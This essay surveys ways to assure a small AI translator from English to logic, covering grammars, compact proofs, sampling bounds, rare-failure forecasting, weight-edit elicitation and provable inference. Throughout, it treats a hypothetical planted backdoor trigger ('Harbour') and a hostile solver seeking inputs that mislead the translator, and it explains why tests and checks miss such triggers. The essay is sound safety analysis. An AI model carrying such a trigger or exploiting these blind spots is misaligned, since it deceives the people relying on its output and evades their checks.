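K and L stand for nouns, such as "site" and "technician", and R stands for a relation, such as "on call for". With ten nouns and five relations in the dictionary, the translator accepts 2 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 sentences. A person can check all of them by reading 17 entries. If no entry mentions Harbour, the translator can't treat Harbour differently from any other site.

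Practical systems of this kind have existed for decades. Grammatical Framework, which the computer scientist Aarne Ranta created, is a programming language for writing such grammars. Each grammar describes meanings as trees and has separate rules for expressing those trees in English, other languages or logical notation. The same rules work in both directions, so a program can also turn a formula into English. Naproche, which mathematicians at the University of Bonn developed, reads mathematical proofs in a restricted form of English, translates them into logic and checks each step with an automatic prover.

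These systems can be wrong about what a person meant, but anyone can look up the rule or dictionary entry that caused the error. Attempto Controlled English, a restricted English from the University of Zurich, orders quantifiers by where they appear in the sentence. A sentence that begins "there is a technician" and later mentions "every site" is therefore read as saying that one technician covers all the sites. A manager who only wanted each site to have a technician would get the wrong formula every time, unless they had learned the rule. The dictionary can also contain mistakes, such as an entry for "on call for" that only checks the contact sheet.

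The main limitation is coverage. A manager might type "need someone at each place tomorrow, and not Ben again". The two-pattern grammar would reject this, and so would a far larger one unless its author had anticipated every construction in the sentence. Adding patterns helps, but it also means more sentences fit several patterns at once. Grammars that cover most of English often find dozens of possible structures for one sentence, and a statistical model trained on examples usually chooses between them. People can still read the grammar, but the choice that matters most to the manager then depends on numbers learned in training.

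### What each kind of model could translate

Only the rule-based systems already translate English sentences into logic. For the others, the closest evidence comes from different tasks:

| | Range so far | What people know |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse models | Python code, simple stories, short Lean proofs | A few circuits in detail, and when 10% to 15% of the nonzero weights matter |
| Hand-written transformers | Exact tasks, including dates in nine formats, and crude judgements about sentences | What each part is for, according to the agent that wrote it |
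| Rule-based translators | Any sentence that fits the grammar | The formula for every sentence they accept |

The rule-based and weight-sparse translators also differ in how they handle sentences outside their range. A rule-based translator rejects a sentence it can't parse, so the manager knows to try again. Any neural network produces an output for every input, so a weight-sparse translator would write a formula for the request about Ben whether or not it had learned to handle such sentences. When people have to rely on a translator, clear refusals may be important enough to justify covering far fewer sentences.

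A firm could keep this advantage and still let people write freely by having an ordinary language model rewrite the manager's message in the grammar's restricted English. Once the manager approved the rewrite, the grammar would turn it into a formula. The language model could still mistranslate the message, but the mistake would be in English, so the manager could see it before anything reached the solver. The manager would have to notice the difference between "for every site there is a technician" and "one and the same technician is on call for every site", which takes some attention, but much less than noticing that ∀ and ∃ have changed places.

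## Can an explanation be turned into a guarantee?

A person can check a rule-based translator by reading its rules, but can't check a trained network this way. For some very small networks, however, researchers have turned an explanation of how the network works into a mathematical proof about its accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method. A *compact proof* establishes a lower bound on a model's performance with much less work than checking every input, because it uses the explanation to skip most of them.

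A program called a *verifier* does the calculation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, define it as a program V that takes a model's weights θ and an explanation π and returns a number such that

V(θ, π) ≤ the model's true accuracy, whatever π contains.

The verifier therefore can't assume that the explanation is correct. Wherever the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the verifier has to assume the worst case, which lowers the bound. Although a false description of a network can pass some of the tests that researchers use, here it would produce a bound that is true but too low to be useful, such as 0%.

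Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns zero, which is a valid lower bound on any model's accuracy. The other runs the model on every possible input and returns the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it lets a verifier prove a bound well above zero with much less computation than the exhaustive check. Gross and colleagues measure that computation in arithmetic operations and treat it as the length of the proof, since a full formal proof would mostly record the calculation.

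### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention layer and no layers of neurons. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and running a model on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

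All 151 models work the same way. The attention layer attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. If the input is 12, 40, 7, 25, the 40 receives about 100 million times as much attention as the 25, so the model outputs 40.

This explanation shortens the proof because attention takes a weighted average of what it copies. A mixture of 12 and 7 can't pull the output further from 40 than the worse of the two could alone. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model is right on every list built from the largest number, the last number and one other number, such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25), it must also be right on lists where the other numbers differ, such as (12, 40, 7, 25). The verifier then has at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations to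 check, in a few versions each. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than the exhaustive check, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average across the 151 models.

Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time. For example, the verifier can lump together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about their combined effect, which should be small because they receive so little attention. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 variants of this kind, which with the two longer proofs makes 102 strategies. These are some of the results:

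| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with cheaper approximations of two parts of the model | 2²¹ | 28.3% |
| Two at a time, with a crude error allowance for one part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

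The averaging trick doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose a verifier must find the lowest possible total of two scores that both depend on the largest number in the list. When that number is 10, the scores are 0 and 5, and when it is 50, they are 5 and 0, so the total is 5 either way. A verifier that minimizes each score separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it combines two cases that never occur together. The trick moves the average effect of the largest number from one score into the other before the verifier takes the minimums, which gives the correct answer of 5.

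Shorter proofs also need more understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues estimate how many unexplained quantities the verifier has to look up in each proof. The exhaustive check leaves about a billion, the proof that takes three numbers at a time about 16,000, and some of the shortest proofs about 4,000. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be higher for models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, so the bound can be used to grade the explanation.

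The difference in computation grows with the length of the list. With 20 numbers, the exhaustive check would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The proof that considers three numbers at a time took under two minutes and guaranteed at least 88.4% accuracy.

A translator could have such a guarantee and still fail on every request that mentions Harbour, because the guarantee covers only an average. But the verifier gets its figure by certifying particular groups of inputs, so it also identifies which inputs the proof covers. A firm could in principle let the translator handle those inputs and send the rest to a person.

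### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches a trained network exactly, and the mismatch usually looks like noise. Suppose there are 10,000 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be about 1. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a verifier has to allow for a total of 100.

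This happened even in the one-layer models. The rule that larger numbers get more attention comes from multiplying several weight matrices together, and the product is very nearly rank one. Treating the product as exactly rank one causes little error. Approximating each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the worst-case error bound is then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If they are right, the problem should get worse with every layer.

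Later papers have extended the method to new kinds of network without removing this obstacle. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. It certifies an input if the idealised network scores the right answer higher than every other answer by more than that distance. The verifier ran three times as fast as the exhaustive check. It guaranteed an accuracy near 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest.

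Many of the failures were informative, because inspection showed that the networks departed from the explanation. The method also helped with the two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to show why researchers need criteria. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from either. They built a verifier for one of the explanations, but its allowance for error far exceeded the winning margin in every network. Earlier experiments that intervened on the network's internal activity had seemed to support that explanation, but they gave similar results even on a network for which it could not be true.

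The models that find the largest number have no layers of neurons, which contain most of the parameters in a typical language model. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, made a start on these with a network that adds two numbers a and b on a clock with 59 hours. It has 512 neurons. In their explanation, each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

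∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b, so the network picks the correct sum. A verifier can bound the difference between the rectangles and the true area without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues count a bound as meaningful if the possible error is smaller than the quantity itself. This is a low bar, and the bound concerns the output of the neurons, not the accuracy of the whole network.

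*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that proofs of this kind still work only on small models because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers. Gross and colleagues had suggested that one way forward is to analyze typical behavior instead of the worst case.

### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now pursues this weaker aim. It tries to produce *mechanistic estimates*, which predict a model's average behaviour by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples. An estimate can be too high or too low, so it guarantees nothing. ARC judges it by whether it is more accurate than an estimate from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

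For example, suppose a neuron multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and replaces negative totals with zero. If the inputs independently follow a standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Someone who instead estimated this average by running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

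The outputs of such neurons no longer follow a bell curve, which makes the next layer harder to predict. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) deal with this by tracking each layer's averages and correlations, along with measures of how far its activity departs from a bell curve. They tested the method on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With four layers, the squared error of their best versions was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

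Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' method is especially good at estimating rare outputs. If an event has probability p, an estimate from N samples has a typical error of about √(p/N). When p is smaller than 1/N, this error is larger than p, so sampling is worse than guessing zero. They tested their method by estimating how often an output exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Their typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. The method outperformed the alternatives they tried until the probability was close to one in 57 million.

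Developers would like such a figure for a translator, because a swap that happens once in a million requests is unlikely to appear in a test of ordinary size. They could also use the estimate in training to make a dangerous output less likely before it had ever occurred. But the results are for networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve, and there is no formula for the distribution of English requests. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also expect that estimates for trained networks will require information about the training process, and those for deliberately manipulated networks will require information about the manipulation. Anyone who hid a trigger for "Harbour" in a translator would presumably not provide that information.

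### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026 ARC published a collection of trained networks that are simple enough to look easy. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, in four families that each perform a different simple task. ARC has spent most of its effort on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
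|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The 10-parameter model chooses between the numbers x₀ and x₁ by the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that gives the right answer. In the other two, the model is right on every pair only if the coefficients are equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The model therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. The share of such pairs is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000, which agrees with the error rate ARC measured.

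ARC also has a test for whether an explanation is complete. The test counts the bits of information someone has to read off the weights to follow the argument, and adds any surprise that remains about the result. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits that training needed to select the model. For this model the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks this plausibly meets the standard. For a deep network, an argument that went through the regions one by one would fail the test, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the argument, and its accuracy estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

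ARC has only partly explained the 432-parameter model. Some of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest number with one item left out. If the list is 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives a maximum of 9, 5 and 9, and the lowest of these, 5, is the second-largest number in the list. ARC understands five neurons in roughly this way, but most of the other eleven have too many connections to separate. ARC also built a 22-neuron model by hand that uses the same idea and is right 99% of the time, but most of the trained model's neurons have no counterpart in it.

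ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter model from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. It said that success on most of the larger models in the collection would be a major breakthrough. People outside ARC have since described what several more of the neurons do, but nobody appears to have produced the estimate ARC asked for. A translator with seven billion parameters is about 16 million times as large as the 432-parameter model.

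Later in 2026 ARC and AIcrowd ran a contest with a $100,000 prize pool for the best estimates of the average activity in random networks. AIcrowd called methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* that careful sampling did better than formulas based on the weights in the first phase. Two teams found that multiplying one formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times as accurate, and nobody could explain why.

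In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that nobody can predict from the weights of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve a simple class of mathematical problems. The director thinks it very likely that good explanations of such behaviour exist, but gives less than even odds that they can be found without much more difficulty than training the model. The essay gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant.

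### What a proof about a translator could cover

Even a perfect proof method needs a precise statement to prove. Gross and colleagues' method can bound any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, but faithful translation has none. Mohammad and Sheikh's definition can't serve as one, because no program can compute which formal statements competent readers would accept.

Developers could state narrower properties exactly. They would first need a fixed glossary that links words to symbols, such as "on call for" to OnCall. They would also have to make the translator always choose the most probable next fragment, so that the same request always produces the same formula. The table shows whether each property would expose each of two faulty translators, one that reverses ∀ and ∃ in the on-call formula and one that reverses them only in requests about Harbour.

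| Property | Reversal in every request | Reversal only at Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Every output is a well-formed formula | Missed | Missed |
| Every name and relation in the formula comes from a word in the request | Missed | Missed |
| Every glossary word in the request has its symbol in the formula | Missed | Missed |
| Listed rewordings of a request give equivalent formulas | Missed | Caught only if the rewordings give different results |
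| Exchanging two site names in the request exchanges them in the formula and changes nothing else | Missed | Caught |
| The formula is equivalent to the one that a written grammar gives | Caught | Caught, if the grammar includes site names |

The properties about symbols don't distinguish between the two on-call formulas, but they do rule out inventing a condition about overtime or silently dropping a site.

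The rule about site names is the most interesting because it exposes a planted trigger without anyone having to specify the right formula. It covers only triggers that are names on the list, so it would not detect a trigger such as a spelling mistake or a date.

Developers don't need a proof to benefit from most of these properties. An ordinary program can check each formula for bad grammar and unexplained symbols before the solver receives it. It can also run the translator a second time with the site names swapped and compare the results. These checks protect the manager's actual request, and they don't require any knowledge of the network. A proof would also show that no future request will fail these checks.

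Only agreement with a grammar catches the reversal in every request. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) pursues this type of goal by proving that a small circuit makes the same decision as a reference program on every input in a declared set. But a firm with a complete grammar could use the grammar itself as its translator. The network is useful for sentences outside the grammar, which the property doesn't cover. The manager's own sentence, "there is a technician on call for every site", fits neither of the two patterns in the small grammar for rotas, because the grammar's author deliberately left out the ambiguous wording.

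Another approach starts from a single request and proves that the mechanism behind its translation stays the same when the request changes slightly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for attention, but only for inputs close to the original. Closeness is measured using the numbers that represent the words. "No site may be without someone to phone" means nearly the same as the manager's request but is probably far from it numerically.

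A compact proof would be worth the trouble only if there were too many sentences to test. The two-pattern grammar accepts 1,000 sentences, so a developer can run the translator on all of them and compare the formulas. But if sentences can be joined with "and", there are a million pairs, a billion triples and a trillion sets of four. A compact proof could cover them all if it showed that the translator handles each part of a request independently of the others. Trained models may not work this way, since Sheng and Fu found that their models used extra components for combined proofs. Without such a proof, the developer can only test a sample of the trillion and infer from the results how the translator handles the rest.

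## How far can behaviour be predicted from tests alone?

Suppose a firm can't prove how its translator handles every request, so it tests the translator instead. It draws n requests at random from the ones its managers send, runs the translator on them, and has an expert read every formula. If the expert finds no mistakes, the firm will still want to know how high the true error rate could be.

### The rule of three

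Let p be the probability that the translator gets a randomly chosen request wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)^n. An error rate is implausible if it would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest plausible rate satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

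p ≈ 3/n.

If a model makes no errors in n tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its error rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher, the probability of seeing no errors would be under 5%. A single error among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Now suppose that the translator swaps the quantifiers only when a request contains a certain phrase, which appears in one ordinary request in a billion. The chance that 3 million random tests include the phrase is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^3,000,000, or about 0.3%:

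| Clean tests | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance that the tests include the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 3 million | One in a million | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 95% |

The rule of three holds here, because a translator that fails once in a billion requests has an error rate below one in a million. But anyone who knows the phrase that triggers the failure can type it whenever they like, so the average error rate over ordinary requests doesn't measure the danger.

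Even error-free test results support only modest predictions. If someone starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, then after n tests without an error they would give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m requests will all go well. After 3,000 such tests, that is about 50% for the next 3,000 requests. A firm with good reason to expect a low error rate could start from a more favourable assumption, but that reason would have to come from something other than the tests.

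### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic argument. They consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours (1.14 million years) between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

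Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be reliable enough for the flight, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, but notes that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that people can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

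Slow systems that people can test quickly are an exception. The flight software receives about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if it received only one a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to 1.32 years.

Suppose managers at a repair firm send its translator only 5,000 requests a year, and the firm wants at most a 5% chance of any wrong formula in that time. The translator then needs an error rate of about one in 100,000. Showing this takes 300,000 tests with no errors, which would take three and a half days at one request per second.

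But someone also has to judge whether each output is right, which Butler and Finelli point out can take much longer than running the program. An expert who read one formula a minute would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to judge 300,000 formulas. A language model could judge them faster. If it caught a share c of the errors, the bound would become 3/(c × n). The model that caught 74% of the swapped quantifiers in Mohammad and Sheikh's test would give a bound of about 4/n, only slightly weaker than 3/n. However, if the judge makes the same systematic mistake as the translator, c is zero for that mistake, and the translator could make it every time without failing a test.

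### Where a translator breaks the assumptions

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and that test requests resemble real ones. Three thousand requests made from ten templates by changing the names of sites and technicians are more like ten tests than 3,000. Real requests also change when the firm opens a new site, hires a manager who writes in long sentences, or starts asking for holiday rotas, and when people learn what a system can do and ask it for more. A bound calculated from last year's requests may not hold after such changes.

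The solver's answers are a more serious problem, because the translator has to turn them into English. A random sample of rotas is a poor guide to what a powerful solver will return. There are 10²¹ ways to fill in a week's rota for three sites with ten technicians. If one rota in a billion led the translator to write a misleading reply, random tests would almost never include one, but a solver would have a trillion to choose from. A hostile solver that had inferred something about the translator, perhaps from how it writes formal statements, could search for one.

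A harmless solver can also cause trouble, because it looks for the best solution to a formal problem, which is often extreme. If the formal statement rewards low travel costs, the optimal rota may put Ana on call at every site every night. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the translator on answers from the real solver, as long as the solver behaves the same way during tests as afterwards.

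### The same request in other words

People phrase requests about the same subject differently. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, measured how much phrasing matters for mathematical statements. They wrote 60 rules that each change one feature of the wording but not the meaning, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". They applied the rules to 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 competition problems, and counted how often a program could prove the two resulting Lean statements equivalent.

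For three specialist translators with seven billion parameters, including one from the Kimina family, it could do so for only 19.8% to 55.6% of the reworded theorems. Older commercial models, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, were no more consistent. When Feng and colleagues sent the OpenAI models the same text twice, the outputs were identical, so the changes came from the wording, not chance.

Most of the inconsistency came from statements that didn't compile, often because the model had used a name that doesn't exist in Lean's library. These failures are fairly harmless in a translator, since a syntax check catches them and the manager can try again. When both versions compiled, they were usually almost identical. The exact percentages deserve some caution because two of the reported results are hard to reconcile. Feng and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if either statement fails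 to compile, but report that both statements compiled in only 7% to 21% of the commercial models' pairs, while giving consistency rates of 19% to 56% for the same models.

Other studies support the general finding. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, found that rewording affected both whether statements compiled and whether they kept their meaning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) reports tests on translating whole proofs. The model ProofBridge beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.1 percentage points on the original wording of some competition problems, but Gemini did better on all four reworded versions. A firm that compared two translators on requests in a single style could easily pick the wrong one.

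### Knowing when not to answer

A statement that fails to compile works like an accidental refusal. The translator would be safer if it also stopped at doubtful requests and returned a question, such as whether one technician has to cover all the sites. This requires a well *calibrated* measure of confidence, so that about 90% of the formulas with a confidence of 90% are right.

Small models do badly at this when they answer factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, answered 12.8% of the questions in one such test correctly and gave a wrong answer to 80% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 13 right and 70 wrong, and gave no definite answer to only about 17. Qwen3.5-9B, more than twice as large, answered 14.7% correctly and gave a wrong answer to 82% of the rest.

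A translator may do better, because the request is in front of it and it has less need to remember facts. There seem to be no comparable figures for small translators, but a firm could produce its own. Suppose a translator makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 requests, and 15 of them are among the 100 requests with the lowest confidence. If the firm sent those 100 to a person, the translator's error rate on the other 900 would be about 0.6%, compared with 2% on all 1,000. If the confidence scores were useless, about two of the 20 mistakes would be in that group, and the error rate on the rest would still be 2%.

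### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Confidence scores can also reveal how close a model came to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that are too rare to show up in a small test. Instead of recording only whether a model misbehaved, they estimate the probability that it would misbehave on each request. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and these grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases:

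log(1/Q(n)) = C × n^(−α),

where Q(n) is the highest failure probability that n requests typically contain, and C and α are numbers that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

The formula means that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, log(1/Q) shrinks by the same factor. For example, suppose the translator's highest probability of swapping the quantifiers is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000 requests. The logarithm (to base 10) has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third each time:

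| Requests | Logarithm | Highest probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly contain no swaps, but according to the forecast, wider use will include requests on which swaps are fairly common.

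Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. With 900 test requests, 86% of their forecasts for 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across tests of different sizes, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, and about a third were too low. These forecasts are imprecise, but counting failures alone would have given only the upper bound.

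The method can't predict a failure that gives no warning. If "Harbour" is a planted trigger, the translator may be just as reliable on "Harbor", "the harbour office" and every other site as it would be without the trigger. The probabilities on ordinary requests then show no trend toward the swap. Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source, so the problem of new sites and new managers remains. The method has one advantage over estimates from the weights, because it needs only a sample of requests, not a formula for their distribution.

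### Does a small size limit what a model can do?

A small translator may still be able to do a lot of harm if the tests miss something. Size limits how many facts a model can store, which is presumably why the two Qwen models answered so few factual questions, but it limits reasoning much less than one might expect. Qwen3.5-9B is only slightly larger than the specialist translators, yet it solves 97.7% of the 500 difficult mathematics problems in MATH-500 (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*).

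Its smaller relative Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 870 million parameters, seemed to be bad at mathematics, scoring 7.9% on the same problems. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the model's weights and asked it to improve them without any training (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. The mathematics score rose to 48.1%, and the score on an instruction-following test tripled. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a replication with Claude as the editor.

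The small model hadn't learned new mathematics. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the share of answers that hit this limit fell from 93% to 33% after the edit. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that the unedited model scores 41.0% with the written reasoning turned off, so a test with this setting would have revealed most of the "hidden" ability without any change to the weights.

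Small edits can still add to that. Syed trained only a few of the model's weights on its own correct answers. Changing 140 weights raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0% when answers had to be short. A larger such edit, applied at half strength on top of Astra's, brought the score to 62.2% with the original length limit. Syed chose that strength as the best of three on the test problems, so the score is slightly inflated, but the other weakened version also scored 59.8%.

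Finding a useful edit doesn't require an expert. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-0.8B to generate changes to its own weights and kept the ones that helped on practice questions. One version differed from the original in 16 numbers and scored 24.2%, up from 7.0%. The explanations the model generated for its edits were often nonsense, such as a sentence about the price of a chair. The best of 352 random edits doubled the original score to 14.0%.

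A search can also miss an ability that is there. When Hu and colleagues had Astra search three times for edits to the small model, the gains were 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. Someone who ran only the second search would have thought the model had little hidden ability. Sometimes a low score probably does mean low ability. Maier reports that Astra could not raise the score of Gemma 3 270M, a still smaller model that rarely repeats itself, above 7.7%. By contrast, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* reports that in models with up to eight billion parameters, setting fewer than 0.05% of the weights to zero can work as well as retraining all of them.

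A test score therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. This matters little for the claim that a translator is accurate as the firm uses it, but a lot for the claim that the translator is too weak to manipulate a manager or help a hostile solver. To support the second claim, developers would have to try different settings, further training and direct edits to the model, and report the strongest result. Even then, they would have shown only that their own attempts failed to bring out those abilities.

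### Is the tested model the one that is running?

If changing 140 of 870 million weights can alter a model's score so much, a test result applies only to the exact weights tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that many evaluations identify a model by its product name, while the company changes the weights, hidden instructions or settings without telling anyone. A firm that rents its translator could therefore end up using a different system from the one it tested.

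Even if the translator always picks the most probable fragment, the same weights can give different outputs for the same request, because computers round their numbers and the order of additions can then change a sum. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Graphics chips split long sums among many processors, and the order of the additions can depend on how many other requests they are handling. The difference is tiny, but it can change which symbol the translator picks if ∀ and ∃ are almost equally probable. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI systems, mentions another cause. Some models send each fragment to only a few of their many "expert" parts, and a small change can alter which ones.

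A translator with seven billion parameters is small enough to avoid most of this. A firm can run it on one type of chip, with fixed software, one request at a time. The same request then gives the same formula every time, so an expert's approval of a formula still applies when the request is repeated, and investigators can reproduce a bad formula from the firm's records. But running the same request twice no longer helps to catch mistakes, because both runs make the same ones. The firm would have to compare different wordings or different models instead.

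A provider can use *provable inference* to show that a rented translator is the one that passed the tests. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fits only one set of weights. It then sends each reply with a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced that reply. If the testers recorded the same commitment, the manager's software can confirm that the reply came from the tested model without access to the weights. The commitment would also have to cover the hidden instructions and settings, or the provider could still change them undetected.

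The proofs take 70 to 95 times as much computation as the replies themselves, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). This may be practical for a small translator that handles 20 requests a day. An auditor who has the weights could instead rerun a sample of requests and compare the outputs, which takes no more computation than the original runs but works only if inference is repeatable. A firm that runs the translator on its own computers can compare the fingerprint of the weights file with the one in the test report. A model with a hidden trigger for "Harbour" would pass all of these checks, because none of them tests whether the translation is right.

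## What does knowing the training data add?

If someone planted a trigger for "Harbour" in the translator, they probably did so through the training data. An auditor who could read that data might find a group of examples in which requests about Harbour are translated with the quantifiers in the wrong order. *Training-data transparency* is the extent to which outsiders can see, search and reproduce what a model learned from. Improving it requires no scientific breakthrough, because developers already have the files.

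### How much developers disclose

Current practice ranges from almost nothing to everything that others need to repeat the training:

| What the developer publishes | Example | What an outsider could find out about a translator |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing about the data | Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | How it behaves in tests |
| A public summary | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Which broad kinds of text it learned from, and perhaps which other models wrote some of it |
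| The weights | OpenAI's GPT-OSS | What it computes for any request, and how edits change it |
| The data and the training code | OLMo 3, Apertus | Which formulas accompanied sentences like the manager's, and whether it would make the same mistake if trained without them |

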